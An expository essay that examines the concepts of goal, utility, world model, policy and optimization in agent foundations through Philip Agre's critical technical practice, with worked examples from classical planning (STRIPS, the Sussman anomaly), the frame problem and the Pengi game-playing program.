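# Hidden assumptions in the concepts of goal, utility, world model and optimization in agent foundations

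## The terms of agent foundations and how critical technical practice examines them

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of agency, goals, belief and decision. Its researchers mainly want to understand advanced AI systems, including ones not yet built, and they rely far more on definitions and proofs than on experiments. The field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, describes the field's aim as clarifying notions such as agency, optimization strength and abstraction philosophically and defining them mathematically. Researchers then hope to prove which kinds of safe system are impossible and which conditions a safe system must meet, and eventually to design systems that stay safe while reasoning about themselves.

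Results in agent foundations use a small set of terms: goal, utility function, world model, policy and optimization. Each has at least one mathematical definition, but most are also used in ordinary speech, and assumptions from that use may carry over into the mathematics. Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT and criticized AI from within the field, developed a way to examine technical fields for such assumptions, which he called critical technical practice.

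### A robot with a cup

Take a robot in an office that must bring a cup of coffee from the kitchen to somebody's desk.

In classical planning, an older approach to AI, a *goal* is a described set of states. Here the set contains every arrangement of the office in which the cup is on the desk, whether the coffee is hot or cold and the door open or shut. The program searches a symbolic model for a sequence of actions that ends in one of these states (grasp the cup, drive to the corridor, turn left, drive to the desk, let go) and then executes it. Such a goal is either met or not met, with no degrees in between. Smashing a vase on the way does not count against the delivery unless the programmer included the vase in the goal's description.

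A *utility function* does have degrees. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's preferences match the ranking by expected value. For example, a robot's utility function might assign 10 to hot coffee on the desk, 6 to cold coffee and 0 to a broken cup. A fast route delivers hot coffee nine times in ten and otherwise breaks the cup, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A slow route always delivers cold coffee and scores 6, so the robot takes the fast route. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding three would change the routes' scores to 21 and 15 but leave every comparison between gambles unchanged. Cold coffee would still lie six tenths of the way from a broken cup to hot coffee, which means the robot would be indifferent between cold coffee for certain and a 60% chance of hot coffee with a broken cup otherwise. The function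 describes a pattern of preference, which could come from any sort of machinery and doesn't require a table of utilities in the robot's memory.

A *world model* is information that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment. The robot's might include a floor plan and the fact that a cup falls if the gripper releases it in mid-air. Researchers disagree about whether this information must be located in an identifiable structure inside the agent.

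A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each state or history. Part of a robot's policy might be "In the corridor with the cup, drive left; in the corridor without it, drive right." If somebody puts the robot back in the kitchen, the remaining steps of a plan are useless, but a robot with a policy can continue because the policy also specifies what to do in the kitchen.

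A policy is usually defined for a *Markov decision process*. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this a typical framework for decision-making problems. It consists of states (where the robot and the cup are), actions, transition probabilities (such as a 95% chance that a grasp succeeds) and rewards (1 for a delivery). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything else that affects what happens next. If a wet gripper slips more often than a dry one, the state must include whether the gripper is wet, or the model is no longer Markov.

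*Optimization* has at least two definitions in the field. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019), a MIRI survey, describes it as choosing a high-scoring option from a space of options, using a function that scores each one. The robot optimizes in this sense if it compares routes and picks the best. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* starts instead from the phenomenon of a system's state being steered into a smaller region of the possible states. The robot optimizes in this sense if the cup ends up on the desk from many starting points, even when people get in the way. The first definition describes a procedure and the second an effect, which a machine might produce without following the procedure.

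Together, these pieces form the field's picture of an agent. *Mathematical tools*, a short guide to the mathematics a theory of agents would need, lists them as an environment that the agent observes and acts on, a model of that environment, values, and the use of the model to choose actions that should make the environment more valuable. Altair, more cautiously, writes only that an agent has "something like a world model and something like a boundary".

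### Where the words came from

The vocabulary comes from several sources. Goals and plans, in their technical sense, come from the problem-solving programs of the 1950s, in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had computers prove theorems and solve puzzles by searching for steps from a given expression to a desired one. People began describing machines as purposeful a little earlier. Agre, in *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), begins the story with wartime servomechanisms, which aimed guns by continually sensing the target and correcting the aim. Psychologists noticed that they could describe such a device as pursuing a purpose. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram then extended the program metaphor to all human conduct in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), where they proposed that mental structures called Plans organise activity, and that a Plan is essentially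 a computer program.

The concept of utility comes from economics and statistics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms ranks the gambles as if by expected utility. They took the probabilities in the gambles as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Such proofs, called representation theorems, concern consistency among choices and do not explain how the chooser arrives at them. Altair counts the von Neumann–Morgenstern model of rationality among the core framings of current research on agents.

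The concept of a world model has roots in both psychology and logic-based AI. Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, treated the prediction of events as one of the most fundamental properties of thought, which lets engineers design a safe bridge instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. He supposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of outside reality in its head, and he meant a physical mechanism that runs in parallel with the thing it imitates. Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who, according to the Science Museum Group's biography, spent the war studying how people work military control panels and cockpits. In logic-based AI, the model became a body of sentences. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, held that a program that acts intelligently needs a general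 representation of the world. They wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal, and they openly said that designing it requires commitments about what knowledge is.

Optimization comes from operations research and control engineering, where mathematicians such as George Dantzig and Richard Bellman looked for the best shipping schedule, stock level or vehicle course. In these problems, a client decides what to maximize and an analyst writes it down. Bellman's work in the 1950s also supplied much of the theory of policies and Markov decision processes. When people apply the same mathematics to an agent, they treat the objective as the agent's own and begin to speak of what the agent wants, although the equations have not changed.

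Only some of the vocabulary comes from classical planning, and a critique of planning will not automatically apply to the rest. Policies are the clearest example. Agre's alternative to planning was the view that people continually decide afresh what to do. A robot with a policy does something close to that, because it consults the present state at every step and acts, without needing to have composed a sequence of actions beforehand. A policy's more doubtful assumption is that the world comes already divided into states and that the robot can tell which one it is in.

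Researchers in the field disagree about whether this mixed inheritance is a strength. *"We are confused about agency"*, a forum essay by someone who works on the subject, cites the long literature in statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and AI, and judges that the shared concepts are probably adequate already. A commenter replies that expected-utility maximization is the current paradigm and has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one exists. The essay is right that the fields share words and a lot of mathematics. But a shared word can hide the difference between an economist's utility function, which is inferred from choices, and a robot's stored objective.

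### Agre's method

Agre wanted rigorous reflection on technical ideas to be part of daily technical work, rather than have philosophers judge AI from outside. He thought AI was already philosophy, done with mathematics and machines. Jethro Masís (2014) reports Agre's reasoning in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, a study of his legacy. AI ideas descend from philosophical ones, and research programmes develop the philosophical systems they inherit. A tension in an inherited system leads the research to an impasse, which is a clue to that tension. Following up the clue takes more than technical work, though it may lead to a new technical agenda.

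The method rests on Agre's observation that a technical term needs both an ordinary meaning and a formal one. When a programmer reports that the cup robot *plans* its delivery, the report is interesting only because everyone knows what planning is. It is justified only because *plan* also has a formal definition, which the robot's data structures meet. Dan Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, makes a related complaint that writing on AI safety takes terms such as *goal* and *value* from human life and applies them to machines with little examination.

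A term with both a broad meaning and a technical one can stretch to cover cases that the technical meaning doesn't fit. Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a series of operations, which covers nearly everything people do. In technical use, a plan was a symbolic structure that a machine executes much like a program. Anyone who denied that people run such programs when they make breakfast therefore seemed to deny that making breakfast has any order to it. Agre found that his colleagues could hardly understand the narrower claim, that the order doesn't come from running a program. He also found that asking a critic to build an alternative did not settle the dispute, because somebody could always describe the new program in the old terms and say it was nothing new.

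The term *world model* can be stretched just as easily. Suppose the office manager paints a blue line from the kitchen to the desk, and the robot delivers its cups by following the line, without a map. One researcher says this robot has no world model, while another says it has one implicitly, because the rule "follow the line" embodies the fact that the line leads to the desk. If the term can be used this broadly, the claim "every capable agent has a world model" is safe from counterexamples, but researchers can no longer use it to work out what to look for inside the robot.

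Agre also noticed that AI researchers readily confused representations with the things they represent. The confusion did little harm in early programs for logic and puzzles, because a formula in memory captures everything about the formula on paper that matters to the proof. But researchers carried the habit over to physical tasks. Diagrams of the "blocks world", a standard test problem about stacking toy blocks, labeled each block with the name the program used for it. These labels hid the problem of connecting each symbol to the right block, which is hard for a real robot.

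Agre advised critics to predict what trouble an assumption would cause in technical practice if it were mistaken, and then to look for that trouble. Finding it gives researchers a reason to reinterpret the difficulty and try another approach, probably one only slightly different, but it does not refute the field. Agre at first thought that one could throw out the old foundations and start again. He gave up that idea partly because of his own programs, including Pengi, which played video games and which he came to think had repeated some of the confusions it was built to escape. Masís concludes that Agre's lasting contribution was more to make technical practice reflective about its own history than to supply a working alternative.

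When a predicted impasse fails to appear, Agre suggests asking whether vague language, notation or the design of an experiment has hidden it. Sometimes one of them has, but a critic who can always give this answer can never be proved wrong. The only protection is to say in advance what should fail and where. Agent foundations is better suited to such tests than the programs Agre studied, because a theorem's conditions are written out, and one can remove a condition and see what happens.

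The field has already found at least one impasse of the kind Agre described. Under one common rule, an agent computes the expected utility of an action *a* by weighting the utility of each outcome *o* by the conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), which equals P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*). Suppose the cup robot knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the fast route. The probability of the slow route is then zero, and computing its expected utility requires dividing zero by zero, so the robot cannot compare the two routes. Demski and Garrabrant trace the breakdown to the agent reasoning about itself as part of the environment, a case that standard decision theory had left out.

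### Embedded and situated accounts

An *embedded* agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold every possible game in mind. The player is separated from the game by a Cartesian boundary, a fixed division between agent and environment that only defined inputs and outputs cross. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, typically assumes the same separation when there is a single agent. The office robot has no such boundary. Its map has to fit into a memory much smaller than the office, coffee can get into its circuits, and another robot running the same program may be coming down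 the corridor, about to make the same turn.

A *situated* account holds that the order in action comes mainly from continuing interaction with particular surroundings, rather than from a plan made beforehand. Agre granted that people use plans, but as one resource among many in deciding what to do now. He thought daily life runs smoothly because people's relations to their surroundings are fairly stable, so the same improvisations work out in much the same way each day. A situated robot might use deictic representations, which identify things by their present relation to the agent and its activity, such as "the cup I am carrying" or "the door in front of me", instead of permanent names such as CUP-17.

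A theory can adopt either account without the other. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is fully embedded, yet they still describe it as having goals and trying to optimize its environment, and they ask how a part of the world could do so. Conversely, a program that uses deictic rules to steer a cartoon figure through a video game is situated but not embedded, because its own code is outside the game. The two are easy to confuse in the older literature because Agre and Ian Horswill, in a passage that Masís quotes, used "embedding" for an agent's habitual paths, customary practices and place among social roles. In present terms, that is closer to being situated.

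The difference determines which results are at risk. A proof that depends on the agent standing outside its world is at risk from an embedded account, but perhaps not from a situated one. The reverse may well be true of a proof that depends on the agent having a fixed goal before it acts.

### Four questions and a corridor

Applying the method to any theorem, argument or system in agent foundations means asking four questions: how its key term is formally defined, what that definition presupposes, what would replace the presupposition in an embedded or situated account, and whether, with that replacement, the result still holds, holds only in a weaker form, or fails.

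For example, a textbook theorem about Markov decision processes assumes that rewards lose a fixed fraction of their value with each step of delay, and that there are finitely many states and actions. Under these assumptions, some policy is optimal from every starting state and chooses each action from the current state alone, without randomness or memory. The key term is *policy*, here a rule that assigns an action to each state. Following such a rule presupposes that the robot knows which state it is in. The notation uses a single letter *s* for both the actual state of the office and the information the robot acts on, which is the confusion of representation and thing that Agre describes.

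The robot now has a camera instead of direct access to the true state. The desk stands in the middle of a short corridor whose two ends look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start at either end. One step toward the desk delivers the cup, while a step the other way bumps the robot into the end wall and leaves it where it was. Delivery earns 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second, 0.81 on the third and so on.

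A robot that knew its position would always score 1. A robot that acts only on its present view and always drives right delivers at once from the left end but bumps against the wall forever from the right end, so it averages 0.5. Always driving left does no better. If the robot tosses a coin at every step, it eventually delivers from either end and averages 1 / (2 − 0.9), or about 0.91. If it can remember its last move and try the other direction, it averages 0.95. The theorem therefore holds only in a weaker form. A best policy without randomness still exists, but it has to depend on the history, and the best rule that uses only the present view chooses at random.

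The problem can also be fixed without changing the robot's memory. If someone paints a stripe on the left-hand wall, the rule "drive right if you see the stripe, otherwise left" scores a perfect 1, because the information the robot lacked is now on the wall. Someone taking a situated view would look for this kind of support in the surroundings. Someone taking an embedded view would examine the memory itself, which is a finite object in the same corridor and can run out of room for the robot's history or be unplugged by a cleaner.

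### Whether a word's origin matters

A mathematician might accept all of this history and still consider it irrelevant, because judging a claim by its origins is a recognised mistake, the genetic fallacy. Perhaps *plan* owes something to wartime systems for aiming guns and *utility* to game theory, but a valid proof remains valid whoever coined its terms and for whatever purpose.

The objection is correct about proofs, and Agre accepted this when he wrote that better descriptions of everyday life "do not disprove technical ideas". But a theorem only establishes how anything that satisfies its definitions and axioms will behave. Applying it to an actual robot requires the further premise that the robot satisfies them, and no proof establishes that premise. In the corridor example, the original theorem remained true but did not apply to a robot with a camera. The audit tests premises of this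 kind, and the history of a word only suggests where to look. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the history is no reason to doubt the result.

How much the hidden assumptions in these terms matter depends on how settled the definitions are. Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025) says that the field studies a real phenomenon almost exclusively through mathematics, and that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair compares this to the theory of computation, where people could make progress without checking against reality once they had a definition that captured what they wanted to build. In a long critical comment beneath the essay, one reader replies that mathematical rigour is unearned until one knows that the model fits the problem, and that the theory of computation may be an unusually lucky case. Another commenter defends armchair work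 by listing its successes, from Galileo's concepts to Turing machines. Those successes are real, but in Altair's own comparison people could stop checking against reality only after somebody had found the right definition, and by Altair's account nobody has yet found one for agents.

The audit is limited because finding an assumption in a definition does not show that the assumption is false of the system in question. Some robots, for example, have exact information about their position because their owners have put a beacon at each end of the corridor, and the textbook theorem holds for them as written.

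## Plans and goals in classical AI, and the Pengi program

Classical planning is a good first case for the audit because it defines *goal* exactly and researchers have spent decades finding where that definition causes trouble. The standard example is STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970 to plan for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Their 1971 paper, *STRIPS*, describes a search for a sequence of operators that turns an initial world model into one from which a theorem prover can derive the goal. In a later retrospective, they recalled that planning research kept to this simple formulation for many years.

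### How a STRIPS planner works

A STRIPS problem begins with a *state description*, a list of the facts that hold at the start. In a typical blocks-world problem, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table:

On(C, A), On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(C), Clear(B)

*Clear* means that nothing is on top. The *goal formula*, On(A, B) and On(B, C), describes a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom.

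*Operators* describe the available actions. Move(x, y, z) takes block x off y and puts it on z, and its description has these parts:

- preconditions: On(x, y), Clear(x), Clear(z)
- delete list: On(x, y), Clear(z)
- add list: On(x, z), Clear(y)

To predict the result of a move, the program crosses out the facts on the delete list, writes in those on the add list and keeps everything else. (The table always has room, so Clear(Table) stays true throughout.)

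STRIPS finds a plan within its model, before any real block moves. It compares the goal with the current description, picks an operator whose add list supplies something missing, and treats that operator's unmet preconditions as new subgoals. Newell and Simon had used the same strategy, called means-ends analysis, in their General Problem Solver.

The goal here has two halves, and if the program achieves one and then turns to the other, it has to undo the first. If it starts with On(A, B), it moves C to the table to clear A, then puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off B. If it starts with On(B, C), both blocks are clear, so it puts B on C in a single move, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. To free A, it has to lift off B and then C, so B is no longer on C.

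A planner that keeps repairing the damage can get there eventually. If it starts with On(A, B), it needs five moves: C to the table, A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Three are enough:

| Move | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | On(C, A) | On(C, Table), Clear(A) |
| B from the table to C | On(B, Table), Clear(C) | On(B, C) |
| A from the table to B | On(A, Table), Clear(B) | On(A, B) |

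The first and last moves serve the subgoal On(A, B), and the move for On(B, C) has to come between them, so joining two complete subplans end to end cannot produce this sequence. The problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose planning program at MIT encountered it in the early 1970s. Later planners solved it by ordering steps only when a conflict required it. The anomaly is therefore a defect of one search method and is not an objection to defining a goal as a set of states.

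### What the formalism takes for granted

The three-step plan comes with a guarantee that anyone who carries out the moves will end up with the right tower. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The state description is complete and true. If somebody has left a fourth block on B without telling the program, the second move fails.
- The names already belong to the right objects, and no step of the plan consists of finding out which block is A.
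- The programmer has listed every action. The program cannot sweep the whole pile aside with the robot's arm unless someone has written an operator for that.
- Nothing changes unless the agent acts.
- Planning ends before execution begins.

The assumption about names causes more trouble in a kitchen than on a table of lettered blocks. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) considers someone whose roommate finishes the corn flakes and opens a new box. A program that names objects has to work out that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136, which takes effort even though the distinction doesn't matter for making breakfast.

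Marcel Schoppers, a planning researcher, illustrated the assumption about change with a baby who wanders among the blocks, knocking them down and moving them. Ginsberg (1989) retells the example in *Universal Planning*. With a baby in the room, the plan is guaranteed to work only if nobody interferes. To handle interference, a robot can check each step's preconditions before taking it and plan again if they fail. Shakey had a program that monitored its plans in roughly this way. Agre objects that monitoring can show that a plan is going wrong but not that a different plan has become better. If a door on a shorter route opens while the cup robot is driving down the corridor, every precondition of the long route still holds, so the robot takes the long route.

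Agre worked on these questions with David Chapman, a fellow student at MIT. In *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* (1986), they called this kind of planning *detached*, because the agent has to reason about hypothetical future situations when it could often just inspect the present one.

### The frame problem and the cost of planning

If these assumptions are mistaken, Agre's method predicts recurring technical problems. McCarthy and Hayes had already found one in 1969, in the paper that proposed planning by logical inference. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to add the premise that somebody who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The programmer has to write such premises explicitly, and with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, there may be as many as *m* × *n* of them. An office with 50 actions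 and 1,000 facts could need 50,000 statements about what stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

STRIPS doesn't need these statements, because any fact that is not on the delete list carries over. But the person who writes the lists has to foresee every consequence of an action. Suppose the cup robot carries its cup on a tray, and the operator for driving to the desk changes only the positions of the robot and the tray. In the model, the cup is then still in the kitchen. Logicians, notably Raymond Reiter in 1991, later found compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged, so the narrow technical problem is no longer an obstacle. The wider problem is to tell which consequences matter. An agent that can look at the tray again has less of this problem than one that relies on a full internal description, which faces it after every action.

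The other trouble is how much computation the search takes. Chapman had started out as a planning researcher, and in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987) he proved that planning is undecidable in general. A planning problem can encode any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists. The encoding needs an infinite initial state, so this result does not apply to a table with three blocks on it. Chapman also proved that, even in finite problems, checking whether a fact will hold at a given point in a plan is NP-hard when the plan leaves the order of some steps open and the effects of actions can depend on the situation. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

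Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists for a finite STRIPS problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every fact is a plain true-or-false statement about named objects. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. Part of the reason is that plans can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is easy to write down in STRIPS, but its shortest solution with *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

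These theorems concern worst cases. In the blocks world, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, in at most two moves per block. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that the hard part is finding the *shortest* plan. The theorems rule out a general planner that is fast on every problem, but Chapman and Agre wanted the stronger conclusion that people do not get through ordinary life by planning. That conclusion also depends on how fast the brain works. Chapman told Marick in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* that people often react to events within a small fraction of a second, and that the brain is too slow to prove a theorem about the right response in that time.

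### Plans as programs and plans as resources

Researchers expected planning to cover ordinary life partly because Miller, Galanter and Pribram had defined a Plan so broadly. Agre (1997) points out that they defined a Plan as a kind of *process* without defining "process", and that they used *Plan* for quite different things. In some places a Plan is a TOTE unit (for "test, operate, test, exit"), a simple feedback loop. Their example was hammering, in which one checks whether the nail is flush, hits it if it isn't, and checks again. In other places a Plan is a branching tree, like a linguist's diagram of a sentence, in which a morning divides into dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, and each of these into smaller actions. They also used the term for a rough sketch with only the main headings filled in.

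The loop and the tree give opposite accounts of where the order in behaviour comes from. In the loop, the number of hammer blows depends on the nail and the wood, and nothing in the hammerer's head fixes it. If people act from a finished tree, the whole sequence is in the head before the first movement. AI researchers adopted the tree but kept the broad definition for talking about people, so they treated any evidence of order in a person's morning as support for stored programs. Agre objects to this equivocation. A defender could fairly reply that Miller and colleagues were proposing a family of hypotheses and did not need to choose among them in 1960. Later planning researchers did choose, and they needed separate evidence for their choice.

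Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, disputed the claim about stored programs after filming pairs of newcomers using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system inferred their plan from the buttons they pressed and displayed instructions to match. It had no access to what they said or looked at, so it often carried on as normal when they misunderstood an instruction. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) also finds an equivocation in the idea that plans are models of action. This can mean loosely that a plan only stands for an action so that somebody can think about it in advance, or strictly that a plan shares the action's structure, as a model of DNA shows how the molecule's parts are arranged.

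Suchman, like Agre, sees plans as resources for action that do not determine it. A canoeist above some rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across to the right. Once in the rapids, the canoeist has to respond to the current from moment to moment, and no plan covers that. The plan is still useful because it brings the canoe to a place where the canoeist's skill has a good chance of working. Plans vary in how much they leave open. A pilot's checklist fixes the order of actions almost completely, but the pilot still has to find each switch and see whether it is on.

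### How Pengi works

Pengi was Agre and Chapman's attempt to build an alternative to planning, and Chapman wrote most of the program. Agre and Chapman (1987) say that it engages in complex, apparently planful activity without explicit models of the world.

Pengi plays Pengo, a video game that Chapman recreated from memory. The player steers a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin kills bees by kicking cubes at them. A cube slides until it hits something. The bees tend to head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a long plan usually goes out of date before the penguin can carry it out.

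Agre and Chapman used deictic representation, which defines *entities* by their part in what the player is doing, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking, and *aspects* as conditions that involve entities, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me. A conventional program would give every bee a name, such as BEE-34, and record its properties. The hyphenated phrases are labels for human readers, and the program itself has only signals on wires. When the player turns from one bee to another, the same wires carry information about the new bee, and the same tactics apply. A program based on logic would get this generality from variables, and would need extra machinery to match its rules to individual bees.

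A particular bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking because of a causal connection that the player has to maintain with it. This scheme produces errors of its own. At an outdoor café, Agre once put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down. When he picked the mug up to drink, the paper started to blow away. He had been treating the paperweight and the cup he was drinking from as two separate things.

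Pengi's visual system maintains these connections. It follows a proposal by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman that people answer questions about a scene by combining a small set of basic operations into *visual routines*. Pengi has about twenty such operations and six *markers*, which work like fingers on the screen and follow the objects they mark. One operation puts a marker on a bee. Others check whether two marked objects are in line, or whether the space between them is empty. Marker 0 stays on the penguin and marker 1 on the bee that currently matters most. Pengi keeps moving marker 2 among nearby moving objects, and if it lands on a bee closer to the penguin than marker 1's bee, Pengi moves marker 1 there too. It uses marker 3 to check nearby ice cubes as possible ammunition.

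The central system, which chooses actions, consists of several hundred logic gates. Its only memory is a set of delay lines that keep the visual system's last answers for one more clock tick. At each tick it receives the visual system's current answers and sends commands to the penguin and to the visual system. Some circuits propose actions and others raise objections, and a proposal goes through if no objection stands. For example, the proposal to use a certain cube as a projectile fails if the cube is already moving or something lies between it and the bee.

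Pengi's best trick uses two ice cubes. When no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks round behind the cube it kicked and kicks it again. Although this looks like a plan with two main steps, the program is only responding to what is on the screen. It makes the second kick because there is now a cube, a bee and a clear path between them, and it would do the same if the cube had got there by accident. If the bee flies off after the first kick, the conditions for the second never arise, and the program has no failed plan to repair.

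Some of the foresight in this trick comes from the visual system, which can look ahead a little by running a marker along a cube's path to find where the cube would stop. The rest comes from the programmers, who knew what tends to happen in the game and wired in suitable tactics. Agre reported that Pengi won from time to time and played a little better than he did. Chapman told Marick that it could track more moving objects than people can but was much weaker than a reasonably competent human player, since he and Agre had given it only a few tactics. Its vision was also partly faked, because the visual operations got their answers from the game's internal data and not from an image.

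Agre later decided that the program had a deeper fault. The player sees the whole board from above, as if from infinitely far away, and has no body that would put it in one place with other things behind it. Any part of the screen might matter at any time. The program also could not rely on the stable arrangements that make daily life manageable, such as a cup that stays on its coaster. It kept track of a bee only by following it across the screen, much as an earlier program of Agre's kept track of blocks by using their names. Agre concluded that Pengi "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped".

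That verdict limits what we can learn from Pengi about action in a kitchen or an office, but it does not affect the narrower result that a program can carry out a tactic of several steps without storing a plan for it. Masís goes further than Agre and argues that nobody can program Martin Heidegger's account of human existence, which inspired the project, without reducing it to a mechanism. Masís may well be right about Heidegger, but this is not an objection to Pengi as engineering.

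### Whether Pengi is a symbolic system after all

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the older, symbolic approach in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something, and a symbol system as one that takes in patterns through its senses, stores and transforms them, and produces patterns that cause movement. The signals for the-bee-I-am-attacking denote a bee and govern what the penguin does, so by this definition they are symbols, though agent-centred ones. Vera and Simon added that the symbolic approach had never required a complete world model or a plan that specified every movement, and that symbolic programs could also react quickly to their surroundings. They concluded that situated action was a useful topic within the symbolic approach, not a replacement for it.

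Several of the researchers Vera and Simon had criticized replied in the same journal. James Greeno and Joyce Moore wanted to reserve the word *symbol* for structures that somebody interprets as standing for something, and held that a person can respond to a handle by grasping it without interpreting anything. William Clancey denied that brains store and retrieve patterns as computers do. Agre protested that Vera and Simon had translated their opponents into their own vocabulary. He had already answered this type of objection in his thesis, where he wrote that calling Pengi's circuitry a plan or its markers variables meant using the words "so broadly as to border on uselessness". A marker relates the machine to something outside it, while a variable and its value are both inside the machine.

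Vera and Simon are right by their own definition, but it is so wide that we learn almost nothing from calling a system symbolic about whether it names individuals, simulates sequences of actions or keeps to a plan while executing it. STRIPS and Pengi differ on all three, as anyone can check by looking at the programs. Agre's distinction between markers and variables is less secure than he makes it sound, because a marker is a stored position that changes when the bee moves, much like a variable updated by vision. The visual updating does matter, because it keeps the stored position accurate, whereas in STRIPS something outside the program has to do this.

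### Whether such systems scale

Ginsberg objected on more practical grounds that circuits like Pengi's would have to be impossibly large for harder tasks. He defined a *universal plan* as a function that assigns an immediate action to every possible situation. With *n* yes-or-no sensors there are 2^n situations. An agent with *a* on-off actuators can respond to each in 2^a ways, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. He then counted the circuits that could implement them. Each of *g* gates is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections starts at one of the g + n gates and sensors, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with *g* gates. To have a circuit for every plan, *g* must grow roughly in proportion to 2^n. With a single actuator, setting the number of circuits equal to the number of plans gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 and 15 billion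 for 40.

Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, which sometimes recommends a poor action. He considered this reasonable for a video game, but not for tasks where an agent can do better by thinking longer. In his version of the story about the baby, somebody whose first block keeps moving might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg saw no reason to think that a compact circuit could contain all such responses in advance.

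Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count covers arbitrary functions, nearly all of which have no pattern. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Unlike a universal plan, Pengi also keeps some memory in its markers.

Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine blocks so that they spell *fruitcake*. Nine blocks allow more than 362,880 arrangements. In one day Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program of Pengi's type with 152 gates, which copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. It marks the bottom block of the model and finds another block with the same letter. It then moves whatever is on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes one step up the model. Chapman ran it on 45 blocks, which have about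 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. The number of arrangements doesn't matter because the program never represents what is in the heap it is clearing away.

Given a model tower with C at the bottom, the same routine would also solve the Sussman anomaly. It would put C on the table, B on C and A on B, the sequence that a planner misses when it takes the subgoals one at a time. It would need no search, because Chapman had programmed in the knowledge that towers are built from the bottom up.

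So the counting argument does not show that Pengi-like systems fail on structured tasks. But in both programs a person had found the structure and wired it in, and Chapman admitted that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and could not detect some kinds of novelty. Machine learning has since removed part of this difficulty. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to choose joystick movements from screen images in 49 Atari games, with no hand-wired tactics, though each game needed its own training. Ginsberg's worry about the baby is harder to answer, since it concerns situations that neither a designer nor a training run has covered. Chapman agreed that many tasks require plans, but he thought that people use plans like instructions, working out how each line applies to the situation at hand. His next game-playing program, Sonja (Chapman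 1990), could act on instructions from a person.

### Deictic goals

A *deictic goal* is a goal stated in deictic terms. Two examples are "the bee I am attacking is dead" and "the cup I am carrying is on the desk in front of me". A STRIPS goal is a set of world states, and the set is the same whichever agent pursues it. Rewording a deictic goal as a STRIPS goal may be harder than it seems.

Replacing the description "the bee I am attacking" with a name gives "BEE-34 is dead", which is correct only until the penguin turns to BEE-35. Killing BEE-35 then meets the deictic goal but not the reworded one. "Some bee is dead" is too broad, since it also counts a bee that another bee has killed with a stray ice cube. Adding a record of which bee the penguin is attacking to the state doesn't help, because the penguin is no longer attacking the bee once it is dead. Two final states can be identical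 even though the penguin was after different bees and met its goal in only one case, so success depends on the history as well as the final state.

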